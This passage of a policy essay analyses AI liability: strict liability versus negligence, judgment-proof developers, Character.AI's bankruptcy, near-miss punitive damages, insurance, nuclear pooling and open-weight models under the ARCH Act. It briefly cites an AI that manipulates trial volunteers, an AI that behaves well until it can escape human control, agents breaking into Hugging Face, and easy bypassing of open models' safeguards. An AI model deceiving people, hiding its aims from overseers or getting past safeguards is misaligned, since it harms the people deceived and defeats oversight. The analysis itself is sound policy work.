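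This history has no control group, and companies had been leaving the vaccine business for other reasons, including low profits. But it fits the theory of uncaptured benefits well. Vaccinating a child also protects other children, whose parents pay the manufacturer nothing for that protection, so a company may stop selling a vaccine that is worth far more to society than the company earns from it.

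The damages also poorly reflected the harm the vaccine caused. Later research largely failed to support the claim that it caused lasting brain damage, so manufacturers were paying to defend themselves over injuries that mostly had other causes. An AI company under strict liability could face the same problem, because taking care would not protect it if a court wrongly found that its product had caused an injury.

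The vaccine makers were mostly large drug companies that could drop one unprofitable product. OpenAI and Anthropic can't give up AI in the same way, but they could more easily withdraw a particular service, such as a free tool that finds security flaws for hospitals, and keep selling the products that make the most money. If strict liability led them to withdraw products, as vaccine makers did, they would probably start with useful ones that make little profit.

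### Rare disasters in a competitive industry

Workplace accidents were common enough for employers to see whether their precautions worked. An AI developer would have much less evidence about its own. In the invented example, a manager who skips the precautions saves the company $100 million, and 95 times out of 100 nothing goes wrong. Even perfect foresight about damages would do little to make that manager more careful if they expected to have changed jobs by the time anything went wrong.

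Ball thinks companies behave this way in practice. He writes that liability alone gives them only a weak incentive to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to ignore such enormous costs. He refers to empirical evidence for this without describing it, but the explanation is plausible.

The model also assumes that developers know the probabilities, but Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits may discourage them from finding out. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that the companies keenest to release AI models may be those that most underestimate the risk, a problem that resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions.

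Suppose the developer in the example thinks every probability is a tenth of its true value. It believes doing nothing carries only $50 million in expected damages, while proper care would cost $100 million. Under strict liability, it spends nothing on precautions and releases the model, expecting a $100 million profit from a project that will cost society $350 million on average. A negligence rule wouldn't stop it either, because it would still rather risk $50 million in damages than spend $100 million on care. The developer would take the precautions only if a rule required them regardless of what it believed.

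Kahn cites a report of executives' private fears, which suggests that they don't underestimate the risk to the industry as a whole. But each company may still underestimate the risk from its own models. If five similar companies are certain that one of them will cause a $10 billion disaster, each should expect to pay $2 billion on average. If each instead puts its own chance of causing the disaster at 5 per cent, it expects to pay only $500 million, and the five estimates can't all be right.

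Competition can lead a developer that judges the risk correctly to release a model too early, even under full strict liability. Suppose a three-month delay would prevent $200 million of expected harm, but a rival with a safer model would win $1 billion of the developer's sales in the meantime. Society would lose very little from the delay, because customers would still get a similar product. But the developer would lose more in sales than it would save in damages, so it wouldn't wait.

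Strict liability would still have some effect on developers who are racing each other. A precaution that costs $10 million and prevents $50 million in damages is worth taking however fierce the competition, and rivals under the same rule have the same reason to take it. Strict liability is therefore more likely to lead developers to improve monitoring and seal their test networks than to accept long delays.

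Damages should also work better against harms that happen often. If agents broke into dozens of clinics and small businesses a year, a strictly liable developer would pay damages regularly and could see which precautions reduced them, much as a factory owner could. The ARCH Act excludes most of these smaller cases and reserves strict liability for catastrophes, where the evidence from factories and hospitals is least informative. Weil's version has no minimum amount of harm, so it would give developers far more chances to learn before a catastrophe.

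## What happens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay

The hypothetical developer in the last section could pay for a $10 billion catastrophe in full. Suppose instead that it has only $2 billion. It can't lose more than that, however large the judgment against it.

| Spending on care | Probability of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to a developer with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
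| $0 | 5% | $500 million | $100 million |
| $100 million | 2% | $300 million | $140 million |
| $300 million | 1% | $400 million | $320 million |

Spending $100 million on care would still benefit society on balance, but it would now save the developer only $60 million in expected damages. The developer therefore spends nothing on care, even under strict liability.

### The judgment-proof problem

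Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Steven Shavell analysed the effect on safety in a 1986 paper. If a company's assets *a* are smaller than the harm *h* an accident would cause, the company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x + p(x)a* instead of *x + p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. It ignores any harm beyond *a*, so it tends to take too little care.

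Liability can influence a company even if it can't pay for all the damage. In this example, spending $100 million reduces the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points, which is worthwhile for any developer with more than about $3.3 billion to lose. A developer that could pay slightly more than a third of the damage would therefore take the right amount of care, although its victims would not be fully compensated.

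Negligence gives companies just below that level a stronger incentive to take care. Under strict liability, a developer with $2.5 billion would expect to pay $125 million if it did nothing and $150 million if it took care ($100 million for the care and $50 million in damages), so it would do nothing. Under negligence, it would owe no damages if it took care, so it would spend the $100 million, provided that courts could tell whether it had.

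A developer's limited assets also affect which projects go ahead. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel the model that earns $150 million. A developer with only $2 billion to lose would release it without any precautions and keep $50 million on average, while society would lose $350 million.

Companies can make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a parent company usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. A developer could therefore run its riskiest tests through a subsidiary that owns very little. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that after a 1998 Supreme Court ruling strengthened parent companies' protection from their subsidiaries' pollution costs, affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent, mainly because they invested less in reducing pollution. This is fairly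 direct evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can lose.

Even a developer with a trillion dollars would expect to pay nothing for the very worst outcomes. As Weil points out, human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a lesser catastrophe could still leave a country without working courts.

### Could the leading developers pay?

Some frontier developers could pay for a great deal of damage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made more than $100 billion in profit in each of 2024 and 2025. It is in a similar position to BP, which spent more than $60 billion on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and stayed in business.

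OpenAI and Anthropic have less to fall back on. Investors put $30 billion into Anthropic in one funding round in February 2026, at a valuation of about $380 billion, but a court can't compensate victims out of a valuation. Both companies spend heavily on computing power, and their holdings change quickly. Much of their value also lies in their staff, reputation and investors' expectations, all of which would suffer after a disaster. They could become unable to raise money just when they needed it to pay damages.

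Past computer incidents give some idea of how large claims could be. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at $10 billion. A well-funded developer could probably survive one bill of that size, but a long blackout across several states could cost far more.

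Compensation for mass deaths would exceed any developer's resources. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal compensation fund paid an average of about $2 million for each person killed. At that rate, compensation for Weil's example of a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $2 trillion. Even Alphabet's annual profit would cover only a small part of that.

Strict liability should therefore give the largest companies a reason to prevent most of the cyber incidents that people currently worry about. It gives start-ups a weaker incentive, and it gives companies of any size a weaker incentive to prevent a pandemic. The ARCH Act applies strict liability only above a high threshold of harm, where developers are most likely to run out of money.

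### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its bankruptcy shows what can happen to injured people's claims when an AI company runs out of money, although it is much smaller than OpenAI and had stopped developing its own foundation models.

Character.AI partly blamed its legal troubles for its bankruptcy. Its blog post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said enormous legal costs had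 contributed, but that its business would have been unsustainable even without them.

The accounts support the second half of that statement. Bot Mutiny, citing Koebler's reporting, gives these figures from the chief executive's declaration:

- The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025.
- Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.
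- In August 2026, after cutting staff and switching to cheaper models, it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

Even in its best month, the company's revenue covered barely half of its average computing bill for 2025. The business was unhealthy even without the injury suits, though they probably hastened its failure and may have frightened off investors. The available figures don't separate the families' claims from lawyers' fees or the cost of dealing with regulators, so we can't tell how much sooner the company failed because of the suits.

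The lawsuits did affect how Character.ai behaved before it failed. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN story, reports that the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. Regulators and senators were also pressing the company, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

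Five families, including Garcia's, had agreed to settle earlier in 2026. Anyone whose claim was still unpaid in October will find it harder to collect. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts that the law prioritizes. Injured people are usually paid after that, sharing whatever is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

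Character.AI may not have much left to pay damages. Investors valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023, but in bankruptcy it declared assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million of debt. At the auction in December, an investment-backed buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the chatbot platform for just over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash.

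In a hypothetical case where ordinary creditors are owed $100 million and only $20 million remains to pay them, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million. Liability insurance could add to that, as could a second defendant with plenty of money, such as Google in the families' earlier suits.

The families probably can't pursue the buyer for the rest. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows. The platform could therefore keep operating under a new owner, while people it had already injured could claim only against the money from the sale. A judge was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't explain how the company would treat the lawsuits.

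### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the company would pay compensation for the harm and punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it took.

He imagines a drug company telling an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The injuries are small enough for a court to compensate, but they show that the system will deceive people to complete a task. A more powerful system that did the same might have caused a disaster.

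In the invented example, the developer can pay $2 billion of a $10 billion catastrophe, which leaves $8 billion unpaid. If near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes at every level of care, a court could charge the developer a tenth of the unpaid sum, $800 million, for each near miss. A developer that took no precautions would have a 50 per cent chance of paying this, which would add $400 million to its expected costs, bringing them to $500 million. Its total expected costs would be $300 million if it spent $100 million on care, and $400 million at the remaining level of care. These totals match society's costs, so the developer would spend $100 million on care because that gives the lowest total.

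American courts might not allow such an award. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution forbids grossly excessive punitive damages. In 2003, it overturned a $145 million punitive award in a case where the compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. It added that when the compensation is substantial, punitive damages of the same amount may be the most a court can award.

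If the near miss is the $40 million hospital breach, an $800 million award would be twenty times the compensation. The court could award at most $360 million under a nine-to-one limit, or $40 million under a one-to-one limit.

| Spending on care | No punitive damages | $40 million per near miss | $360 million per near miss | $800 million per near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $120 million | $280 million | $500 million |
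| $100 million | $140 million | $148 million | $212 million | $300 million |
| $300 million | $320 million | $324 million | $356 million | $400 million |

*Expected cost to a developer with $2 billion. The figures leave out ordinary compensation for near misses and assume that it never has to pay for both a near miss and a catastrophe.*

The nine-to-one limit still allows $360 million, which is more than the roughly $133 million needed to make the developer spend $100 million on care. The one-to-one limit is too low. Both limits would be useless after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if the compensation were, say, $1 million.

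Weil's supporters might reply that courts can also consider the harm a defendant nearly caused. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side millions. But in 2007, in a case about a smoker's death, the court explained that the potential harm had to be to the plaintiff. It also held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people who aren't in court. A hospital could therefore point to its own potential losses, but Weil wants the award to reflect everyone else's too, which is much harder to fit within these rulings.

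Another difficulty is that most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, whereas Weil wants to charge companies for the risk that remains after they have done their best. A legislature could change that rule but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages. It might do better to create a civil penalty for near misses, payable to the state. The limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation wouldn't apply in the same way, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

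Even if the law allowed such awards, a court would have to estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. If it thought a catastrophe was a hundredth as likely as a near miss, instead of a tenth, the right award in the example would fall from $800 million to $80 million. Weil accepts that researchers would have to develop better ways of measuring such risks.

The proposal also works only if enough near misses occur. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but that ten would be too few for the most extreme risks. A $1 trillion catastrophe would need about 500 near misses if the developer could pay only $2 billion each time.

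Weil notes that a capable AI system with harmful goals could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so it might not cause any smaller harms first. The threat of having to pay $800 million would also give a developer another reason not to disclose harm that its victims hadn't noticed.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure against harm they can't afford to pay for. In the example, the developer would have to buy $8 billion of cover on top of its own $2 billion. If the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $400 million if the developer took no care, $160 million if it spent $100 million on care, and $80 million if it spent $300 million. Adding the developer's spending on care and the damages it could expect to pay itself again gives total costs of $500 million, $300 million and $400 million, so it would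 choose the right level of care, $100 million.

This works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If the insurer charged everyone $400 million, care wouldn't lower the developer's premium, and the developer would again do best by spending nothing on care. A small policy may not help either. With $1 billion of cover, the developer's costs would be $150 million without care and $160 million with it.

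Some encouraging evidence comes from Texas, which in the early 2000s began enforcing a requirement that oil and gas producers guarantee the cost of cleaning up their wells, usually by buying a bond. The economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6 per cent of producers left the market straight away, mostly small companies with poor environmental records. Blowouts and water contamination fell sharply. But the companies selling the bonds had decades of experience with oil wells, and no insurer has that much experience with frontier AI.

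Insurers have been moving both toward and away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a business's general liability policy may no longer cover harm from its chatbot. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to do so at the time. Berkley's proposed wording covered practically any claim involving the use of AI.

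Specialist insurers have started covering AI risks that other insurers exclude. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers losses when an AI tool works badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against its own standard before it insures them. Their policies typically pay at most tens of millions of dollars, which would help with the hospital breach but would cover less than 1% of a $10 billion catastrophe.

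The largest insurance policy reported for a frontier developer wouldn't come much closer to covering the damage. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was far lower. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company using an AI agent, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers usually rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but copies of the same model can all fail at once.

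A law that required $10 billion of cover tomorrow would therefore amount to a ban for any developer that couldn't put up the money itself. A lower requirement that rose as the insurance market grew would be more practical. Developers might also get better terms if they kept better records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that a company can improve its access to insurance by thoroughly documenting how it manages its risks.

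Insurance also can't always cover the punitive damages in Weil's proposal, because some states, including California, don't allow insurers to pay them. A developer there would have to pay the damages for its near misses itself, which preserves the deterrent until its money runs out.

### Pooled funds and the nuclear example

In the 1950s, private insurers were also unwilling to cover the full cost of a nuclear accident. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this by limiting what the industry could owe. Kierans and colleagues describe the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Today, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly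 $16 billion. Above that, the companies owe nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

In return, victims of a serious accident get something close to strict liability, because operators have to give up most of their usual defences. They also get a source of money that doesn't depend on one company's survival. The shared fund has never paid out. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An accident as expensive as Fukushima would exhaust the fund several times over, since that plant's owner has paid more than $70 billion in compensation, with substantial help from the Japanese state. Even so, Congress renewed the American scheme in 2024 for another 40 years.

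Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, a cap has much the same effect as a company's inability to pay, because the company has no financial reason to worry about harm above the limit.

A pool without a cap has a similar problem. Suppose five developers, each with $2 billion, agree to contribute everything they have if any one of them causes a $10 billion catastrophe. Victims would receive full compensation. But each developer would still pay only $2 billion for its own accident, so a developer acting alone would still spend nothing on care. If all five did that, each would expect to pay $500 million, mostly for its competitors' accidents. If all five spent $100 million on care, each would expect to pay $300 million, including the cost of care. They would therefore gain by agreeing on precautions and checking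 that everyone took them.

Nuclear operators did roughly this after Three Mile Island. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants and grades what they find. An industry insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The operators were probably motivated less by the shared bill than by fear that another serious accident could lead the government to close every reactor in the country. AI developers may fear public anger in the same way. But they compete with one another much more directly than electricity companies do, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

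Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers that document their safety work properly, and that capping certified developers' liability would encourage them to apply. This is better than Illinois's SB 3444, provided that the certificate is hard to get and that a fund pays the victims. A certified developer would still have little financial reason to prevent harm above the cap, so the certifier would have to press it to do so.

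California designed its wildfire fund to keep some of that pressure. State law already made electricity companies pay for fires their equipment started, even if they hadn't been careless, and in 2019 the utility PG&E went bankrupt facing about $30 billion in potential claims. Its settlement with fire victims was worth $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. Later in 2019, the state set up a $21 billion fund, financed by the utilities and their customers. A utility that draws on the fund has to repay the money if regulators decide it acted imprudently. The repayment is capped if the utility held a valid safety certificate when the fire started, but normally not otherwise.

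## What strict liability would do to open-weight models

Insurance and shared funds work best if someone can keep reducing the risk after a model is released. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it doesn't control the copies, which makes open release the hardest case for strict liability.

### Why the developer can't price the risk

Suppose a company sells access to a model for $200 a year, and each customer causes $10 of harm to outsiders on average. Under strict liability, the company can cover that harm by charging $210. If criminals find a new way to misuse the model, the company may notice it in its logs and block it. A company that gives away weights has no subscribers to charge and no logs to check, and the damages it owes would depend on what strangers do with their copies for years afterwards.

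Safeguards are also less effective in open-weight models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face and reports that making one takes little expertise or money. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse, or keep the weights private. Either way, it has to take nearly all its precautions before release.

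*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing power, it could produce a web page that read visitors' files and stole their passwords. If a criminal did the same on rented machines, Z.ai would have no way of knowing.

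### What critics fear losing

Critics worry first that strict liability would hinder independent research. Outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and a developer that fears lawsuits may allow little. Ramakrishnan thinks publishing the weights of some models may benefit society despite the risks, because it enables independent safety research and reduces the dangers to privacy and competition of having only closed models.

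Open models are also cheap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and its Chinese rival Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic had made its money. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a standard index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla's examples include two that no large company was likely to build: a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for the Māori language, and a model that runs on a farmer's phone without a signal and diagnoses disease in cassava leaves.

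The critics' most practical objection is that developers within reach of American courts would stop publishing weights while others carried on. American developers of open models had already become less prominent without any such law. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key releases in which the last American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, and the four that follow in 2026 are all Chinese. Amazon has since released a strong open model, Ergo. But Amazon has plenty of assets for victims to claim and earns most of its money elsewhere, so under strict liability it might well decide not to release another.

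Strict liability could also make a developer pay for more harm than its model adds when a similar model is already free to download. Suppose criminals do $1 billion of damage a year with a Chinese open model, and an American company is thinking of publishing a slightly better one. If it does, some criminals switch, and the damage becomes $400 million with the American model and $650 million with the Chinese one, so the release adds $50 million of harm. If defenders and researchers gain $200 million, the release is worthwhile. But the developer could face claims for the whole $400 million, so it would keep the model private.

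The charge would be about right for a release that broke new ground. Suppose no comparable free model existed and criminals could do only $100 million of damage. If the release raised that to $1 billion, $950 million of it done with the new model, the developer would face $950 million in claims for adding $900 million of harm. (All these figures are invented.)

In the first case the developer might argue that it didn't cause the damage, because the attackers would have used the Chinese model anyway. Judges may be reluctant to accept this, since every developer of a similar model could make the same argument and the victims would have nobody to sue.

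### How far behind are open models?

The amount of harm a release adds depends on what else people can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before each open release a closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, and Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

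Open models trailed by more in hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That comparison dates from October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

A delay of half a year is useful to defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to a model that could build attacks on its own. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. A rule that delayed open releases could lengthen this head start, but the models that have ended it or will end it, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are Chinese. An American rule that stopped only Amazon would have given defenders almost no extra time.

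Of the two Chinese developers, Moonshot has done much more than Z.ai to prevent misuse of its model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, so it failed about twice as often, although its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

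Moonshot's decision shows that a developer can take costly precautions without strict liability. It also gives courts in negligence cases a benchmark for other releases, because a developer that left the same material in would have to explain why. But the 81 per cent score suggests that one precaution may achieve little when an attacker mainly needs general programming skill.

There is some evidence of growing danger. Lambert (2026), who specialises in open models, wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people had named "Black October". Lambert thought it marked the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and the disclosures alone don't establish whether anyone used an open or a closed model to find the flaws.

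American businesses increasingly depend on Chinese open-weight models. In a November 2026 report, two Republican House committee chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairmen called this a security risk and wanted the country to build up American open models. A law that deterred Amazon from publishing weights would work against that goal.

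### The case for including open models anyway

Weil conceded in 2024 that safety rules might substantially inhibit open-source development, but he thought the danger justified this. He wrote that developers should restrict access to a system unless they are confident that it can't cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. He also wanted developers of hazardous systems to carry insurance. Insurers would probably refuse to cover a model that anyone could alter and nobody could recall. On Weil's view, that refusal would be useful because the law should discourage releases that no insurer will cover.

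Weil added that America shouldn't spend public money competing with China while giving it powerful American models. That argument is weaker now that the strongest open models are Chinese.

An exemption for open models would also create a loophole. A developer strictly liable for its hosted service could publish the weights and leave a small company with few assets to run them. Developers of the most dangerous models would then have the strongest reason to release them where nobody could monitor them. For similar reasons, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for malicious use of open-sourced weights in a 2023 Senate statement. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should …* highlights this recommendation.

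Some legal scholars reject an exemption for open-weight models without endorsing Weil's rule. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits when they hurt people and that most American states abandoned in the twentieth century. Choi accepts that giving away a model can do a lot of good, but still expects the donor to take due care. Open-source developers sometimes reason this way too. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay that uses the web software Drupal as its example, assigns responsibility to whoever could have changed the outcome. The developer of an open-weight model controls training, testing and the decision to release.

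Without a new statute, judges would be less likely to apply strict liability to publishing weights than to running agents. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to treat selling or distributing a dangerous item as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how people use it. A 1985 Oregon decision protected a gun maker on these grounds. OpenAI was using its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, whereas Z.ai would only be the distributor if a stranger used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox users.

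Supporters of strict liability can also say that it would not apply to most open projects. A cassava model, for example, can't kill 100 people, so a law limited to catastrophes would not cover it. This answers only part of the objection, because small projects often start from weights that a large company has published, and they would suffer if the company stopped publishing them.

### The ARCH Act's clause on weights

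A separate paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act covers open releases. It would make a frontier developer that publishes weights strictly liable, for five years after release, for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the weights or from any model derived from them.

The bill's paragraph on weights may treat developers of open models more leniently than developers of closed ones. The general rule makes a developer liable for all catastrophic harm, with no mention of foreseeability and no five-year limit. A victim would argue that the paragraph on weights adds to the general rule by covering altered copies. The developer would reply that a specific rule normally displaces a general one, and that the paragraph's foreseeability and five-year limits would otherwise have no purpose. The developer's reading seems slightly stronger. Under that reading, a company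 would owe less for a catastrophe in the sixth year if it had given up control of the model than if it had kept it.

The paragraph also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. A court would probably take the term to mean a frontier model.

Five years is a reasonable period if capabilities keep advancing, because by then an attacker would normally have much better free models to choose from. But the period runs from the original release, so a modified version that appears in the fourth year is covered for only one more year.

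Whether "reasonably foreseeable" brings fault back in depends on what a court asks the developer to have foreseen. Consider three disasters involving the same published weights:

- A gang strips out the refusals and blacks out a city. Thousands of stripped models already exist and developers warn about cyberattacks constantly, so this is plainly foreseeable.
- A developer removes virology from the training data, but a criminal puts it back and makes a pathogen. The developer took a sensible precaution. It would probably still lose, because researchers know that later training can restore what a developer leaves out.
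- Four years after release, someone invents a way to combine thousands of copies into a system that can do things no single copy could. The developer might persuade a jury that nobody could have predicted this.

In the second case a careful developer pays, so the clause is still strict. Negligence depends on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the developer responded to it with reasonable care, while liability under the ARCH Act depends only on the danger. Lawyers would still argue over test results and internal warnings, as they would in a negligence trial, and a developer might prefer not to test for dangers it could later call unforeseeable. The word "reasonably" weakens that incentive, since a jury could decide that a developer ought to have known.

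The bill covers criminal misuse more clearly for open models than for hosted ones, because it applies to harm from "any deployment" of the weights. It exempts accredited universities and websites that host the weights. It would also exempt anyone who removed the safeguards, unless they were a frontier developer too, though other laws would still apply to them.

When one model is distilled from another, meaning trained on its outputs, the bill counts the original model's developer as part of the "chain of development". If a foreign laboratory distilled Claude against Anthropic's terms and published the weights of the copy, Anthropic might share liability for the damage, even though it had released no weights itself and had tried to prevent the copying. The bill excludes contributions that are too remote, and Anthropic would argue that its own fell under that exclusion.

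### Which models pass 10^26 operations?

When Weil wrote in May 2024, no model had reached 10^26 operations. About a year later, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had used several times that amount, and the leading closed models of 2026 have almost certainly passed it. Most developers no longer publish how many operations their models used.

Open models appear to use much less. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024, which is over a third of the threshold. Outsiders can roughly estimate the figure for newer models by multiplying the number of parameters active at once by the number of training tokens (word fragments), and then by six. Raschka's catalogue gives Ergo 55 billion active parameters, so Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba used 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models.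 With that many, Ergo would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold. This is only a guide, because later training by trial and error could add a good deal.

But the ARCH Act's threshold applies to the company, not to each model. OpenAI would therefore probably be liable if its small gpt-oss model caused a catastrophe, because the company has almost certainly passed the threshold with another model. A Chinese laboratory that had never passed the threshold could publish the weights of a stronger model without being liable under the Act. If Moonshot and Z.ai are still below the threshold, the bill might discourage American companies from releasing weaker models while leaving out the models that worry people most.

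A performance test like SB 1047's would close that gap, but small developers would then be less certain that the law left them alone.

### California's dispute over SB 1047

Critics of SB 1047 made many of the same points about open models in 2024. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, and open-source supporters pointed out that a developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. Its sponsors amended the requirement to cover only models under the developer's control. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result. The ARCH Act doesn't transfer responsibility in this way, so the original developer would remain liable for derived models.

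The amendments didn't end the opposition. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in June 2024 that liability should arise only from applications built for particular customers, never from the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible even under negligence, although he would limit liability for misuse. In his veto message, Newsom mostly criticised the bill for judging models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

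Critics expected SB 1047 to damage open-source development even though it didn't impose strict liability, so switching from strict liability to negligence would not satisfy everyone who opposes strict liability for that reason.

### Europe's exemption

The EU's new product liability directive does not cover non-commercial open-source software, so a volunteer who publishes a model is exempt. A company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including those in the free model.

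The position of a company like Moonshot is less clear. It charges nothing for the weights but sells access to the same model, and a free release is good advertising. Ramakrishnan finds a similar distinction in American product liability law, which arguably covers a release made for commercial advantage but almost certainly doesn't cover one made without such an advantage. Negligence law can apply to both kinds of release.

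People also disagree about what "open source" means. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the term "open spectrum", because developers may publish different combinations of weights, code and training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition requires. A European court could decide that weights alone don't qualify for the exemption. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by naming weights explicitly.

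The Future of Life Institute opposed the exemption while the EU was still negotiating it. In the institute's 2023 paper, Fernandez asked for liability to cover open models whether or not they were commercial, because companies could use the "open" label to avoid scrutiny and nobody could withdraw a dangerous model once it was released. She accepted an exemption for purely academic use.

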